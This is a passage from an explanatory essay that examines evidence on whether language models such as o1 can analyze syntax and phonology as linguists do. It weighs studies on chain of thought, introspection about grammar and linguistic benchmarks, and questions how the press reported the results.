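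On the poster, Dąbkowski and Beguš claim more mildly that o1 may have the "most advanced metalinguistic abilities" of any model. They still credit the 2023 paper with first showing that language models can analyze sentence structure, which implies that GPT-4 could do so to some degree. The milder claim fits the scores better than a sharp division between the two models. It also does not call o1 the first model with these abilities, which the experiment could not establish because it included only one model from a company other than OpenAI.

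## Do the results show that a language model can analyze language as a linguist does?

o1 might have worked out its correct answers from the data, as a linguist would, or recalled something close to them from its training text. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes had made up the test sentences and languages, so o1 could not have seen the answers. It had almost certainly read about the methods, though. The authors chose X-bar theory partly because it is so prominent in the literature that the models had probably learned its notation. That is no objection in itself, since linguists also learn the notation from textbooks. What matters is whether o1 could apply it to new material.

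The unnatural sound rules are the best evidence that a language model could analyze language as a linguist does. Beguš and colleagues point out that linguists rarely discuss such rules, if at all. One of the rules voices obstruents at the end of a word. A model that relied on memory would probably have replaced it with the familiar German rule, which devoices them, but o1 got it right.

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes list only four kinds of unnatural rule, however, against 22 natural ones, and they report a single score for all 30 languages. Many of the natural rules are common, such as the one that makes vowels nasal after "m" or "n". In those cases, o1 could have recognized a familiar process in unfamiliar words. Linguists do this too, but it is easier than finding a rule that nobody has described. Still, knowing the textbook cases was not enough, since GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had presumably read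 many of the same textbooks and rarely found the right environment.

Familiarity seems to matter for later models as well. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, had six models rework 45 English sentences, step by step, to fit each of nine grammars for invented languages. The models tended to make more word-order errors when the order was rare among the world's languages, even though putting the object first is in principle no harder than putting the verb first. The correlation was weak (0.29). By far the worst results came from a grammar that combined several rare features, but it also had very complicated word forms, so rarity may not be the only reason.

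Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average error score of about 15 (0 is perfect) after seeing four worked examples. GPT-5 scored about 35. Like o1, both are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. But Taguchi and Sproat gave the models the grammar and asked them only to apply it, whereas o1's task in phonology was to find the rule.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also uses tasks that resemble invented languages. In one translation task, GPT-4o had a median score of 0.65 on a similarity measure and OLMo, an open model, had a median of 0.40, while random strings scored 0. The models were clearly not guessing, but we cannot tell from a similarity score whether they could have stated the rules.

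Language models' recall of facts about real languages is patchy. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned a reference atlas of 192 features in 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a given language has a single word for "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o did best, with an accuracy of 0.367. That is above the 0.234 expected from random guessing but below the 0.539 from always picking the most common answer to each question. GPT-4o did better in areas of linguistics with more web pages about them, and all the models did better on languages with a larger digital presence.

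Arčon and colleagues call this metalinguistic knowledge, but it is knowledge of facts that a linguist would look up in the atlas if the language were unfamiliar. They tested GPT-4o (from 2024), Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, none of which is a reasoning model, and instructed them not to explain their answers. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what o1 or its successors can do with new data.

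### Chain of thought

Beguš and colleagues speculate that o1 did better than the other models because of its chain of thought. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use each step as input for the next. In the language that doubles its fricatives, for example, it could start with the rule that fricatives double before any vowel, find that "abɣa" is a counterexample, and revise the rule. The researchers compare this to how human linguists work through a problem.

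Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes also present the result as a challenge to Katzir's claim that more time does not help ChatGPT. People can know a grammar and still make mistakes when they run short of working memory, but Katzir argues that a language model has no such gap between competence and performance. When GPT-3.5 called the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog nonsensical, he told it to think a bit longer, and it gave the same answer.

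o1's success suggests that later models can make use of extra steps, and GPT-4's corrected trees had already pointed that way. But the 2025 experiment did not test the effect of more time, because nobody asked o1 to think for longer or shorter. Stronger evidence against Katzir would be a set of sentences that one model gets wrong after a little reasoning and right after more. Even that would leave his main argument standing, which is about how little speech children need to learn a grammar.

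The comparison between o1 and GPT-4 cannot isolate the effect of the chain of thought, because the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI trained o1 later and by different methods, perhaps on different text, and any of these changes could have improved its results. A cleaner experiment would test one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LINGGYM*, made a similar comparison on another task. They took 19,612 example sentences from published grammars of 18 little-documented languages, hid one word in each, and asked models to pick it from four options. In the easiest condition, the models also saw a word-by-word gloss, the grammar's explanation of the construction and an English translation. Of two reasoning models tested in that condition, DeepSeek-R1 32B got 81 percent right, the best score, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 74 percent. Asking models to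 reason step by step did not clearly improve their scores.

The reasoning models had no consistent advantage either. DeepSeek-R1 32B narrowly beat Qwen2.5 32B, a conventional model of the same size, which got 78 percent. But in the 7B versions, DeepSeek-R1 got 54 percent and Qwen2.5 got 71.

These results weaken the idea that chain of thought helps with every linguistic task, but they do not refute the explanation of o1's lead. Choosing one word probably takes fewer steps than drawing a tree or comparing 40 words, and telling a model to reason is different from training it to. Yang and colleagues also supplied the relevant grammatical explanation, so their models did not have to discover a rule, but they still had trouble applying one. For example, in a sentence meaning "I see my three goats that you gave to me" in Moloko, a language of Cameroon, DeepSeek-R1 32B chose the verb form that means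 "give to you".

### A model's knowledge of its own grammar

Linguists often analyze their native language by consulting their own sense of what sounds right. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes write that it remains to be seen whether a model can reason from its own knowledge of language in this way, though they think o1 is "moving in that direction". A correct syntax tree doesn't show that o1 reasons this way, because it may have drawn the tree using a procedure learned from syntax textbooks.

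Researchers can compare the two kinds of knowledge in models whose probabilities they can read. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, asked models of the time about sentences and measured the probabilities the models assigned to them. The probabilities were a better guide to grammar than the answers. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a grammatical pattern even if it answers a question about it incorrectly.

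Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether a model's answers reveal anything about that model in particular. They used 21 open models, including the Llama 3.1 405B that Beguš and colleagues tested, and 1,048 pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. They measured each model's direct preference like this:

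`direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)`

P is the probability the model gives the sentence. They then measured its stated preference with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model can introspect on its own grammar, its stated preferences should predict its own direct preferences better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. Some of the models were nearly identical, differing only in the random numbers their training started from.

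The models answered accurately, but their answers matched their own probabilities no better than such similarity would predict. Agreement between answers and probabilities was low, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored higher on their answers than on their probabilities. This suggests that their answers draw on something besides the knowledge they use to predict words, perhaps what they have read about grammar.

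*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) disputes the use of probabilities to measure a model's grammar. If they are a poor measure, a mismatch with them does not show that the model lacks insight into its grammar. But Song and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they asked the models which of two words better continued a text. In that task, the probabilities are the model's predictions. They again found no sign of self-knowledge.

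There is some evidence on the other side. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character, did so better than other models trained on the same facts. The advantage did not extend to properties of longer responses. Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were, but acknowledge that larger commercial models might succeed where theirs failed. They tested no reasoning models and asked for no trees, so their result is only a reason for caution about o1.

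*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, also distinguishes using language from making explicit judgments about it. The commentary says that base models, which have only learned to predict text, assign sensible probabilities to sentences but appear unable to say which ones are grammatical. That claim is probably too strong, since the base models Song and colleagues tested did better than chance. In informal tests, GPT-5 produced grammatical but meaningless sentences as well as adults do, while base models struggled to produce truly meaningless ones.

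A model could lack insight into its own grammar and still do useful linguistics. Linguists analyze languages they do not speak, and o1 did the same in the phonology task, where the invented languages were new to it. It could have found the 19 correct environments without any self-knowledge. The doubt about insight applies mainly to the trees, and only if someone takes them as a description of how o1 itself processes English.

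### Arguments from failure and from human tests

Some critics go further and argue that the models do not represent linguistic structure at all. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model newer than o1. They report that it passed simple tests, such as the well-known "strawberry" test, but failed to generalize basic rules of phrase structure. Their paper and the study of o1 appeared in different journals in December 2025.

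The failures are evidence that a reasoning model's command of syntax could be uneven even when it drew good trees. The conclusion in the title is harder to support because, as Hu and Levy warn, a model can fail a question about a structure that it nevertheless represents. The title is also broad for a test of one small model. It names ChatGPT, a product that has run on many models, whereas the title of the preprint by Murphy and colleagues named only o3.

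Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to using linguistic tests as evidence for or against a model's competence, the knowledge of language in a speaker's mind. Linguists designed many of these tests to reveal competence in humans. Models learn differently and, they argue, have no competence in the human sense. They compare models to airplanes, which fly, but not the way birds do. They still consider tests that measure what a model can do useful, as long as nobody draws conclusions about competence from them.

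On this argument, o1's scores still measure how well its analyses fit the data, because whether a rule fits 40 words doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the scores can't establish that o1 reached those analyses as a person would. Beguš and colleagues mostly respect this limit when they describe their tests as a way to compare models. They go beyond it when they conclude that metalinguistic ability, which they call one of the few uniquely human properties of language, can emerge in neural networks. Their conclusion holds for the ability to produce analyses, but not necessarily for the awareness of language that "metalinguistic ability" suggests in people.

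### "As Well As a Human Expert"

Beguš also made the larger claim in public. "Not only can they use language, they can reflect on how language is organized," he told Pohl, who wrote about the study for Berkeley. He called this ability "one of the rare things that we thought was human-only". Pohl writes that the team fed the models "120 complex sentences" and had them diagram each one, but 30 of the 120 items were lists of invented words, which called for no diagram.

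Quanta Magazine asked two computational linguists who had no part in the study about it, and both were impressed. David Mortensen of Carnegie Mellon University had not expected such strong results, especially on the invented languages. Some linguists have said that language models are "not really doing language", and he thought the study looked like "an invalidation of those claims". He said current models have some trouble generalizing because of the way they learn, but he expects later ones to overcome this. Tom McCoy was particularly surprised that o1 could recognize ambiguity. But the other models also recognized it nearly every time, and o1 stood out only in the syntax trees it drew.

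No human scores support the magazine's headline, and neither comment makes up for that. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes describe o1 as "still often far from perfect" and suggest that teachers use its answers in class and let students find the mistakes.

The test also left out much of what an expert does. Each invented language illustrated a single process, and the prompt listed the sounds to watch. A linguist working on an undescribed language has to notice which patterns exist and work out rules that interact. Puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students, come closer to this. Arčon and colleagues review two 2025 benchmarks built from them, *IOLBENCH* and *LingBench++*. On both, the models of the time struggled to infer rules from data, and on *LingBench++* they did worst on sound rules and on systems with several rules.

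The study of o1 could not have detected originality, because the graders marked the answers against analyses that linguists already accept or rules that the researchers had built into the test. Beguš and colleagues leave it to future research whether a model can propose a theoretical solution that no linguist has thought of. Testing this would require data that linguists have not yet explained and a way to judge an analysis without an accepted answer to compare it with. Quanta Magazine wrote in October 2025 that no model had come up with anything original about language, but that was more than a year ago, and AI models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so the remark is a poor guide to what they can discover.
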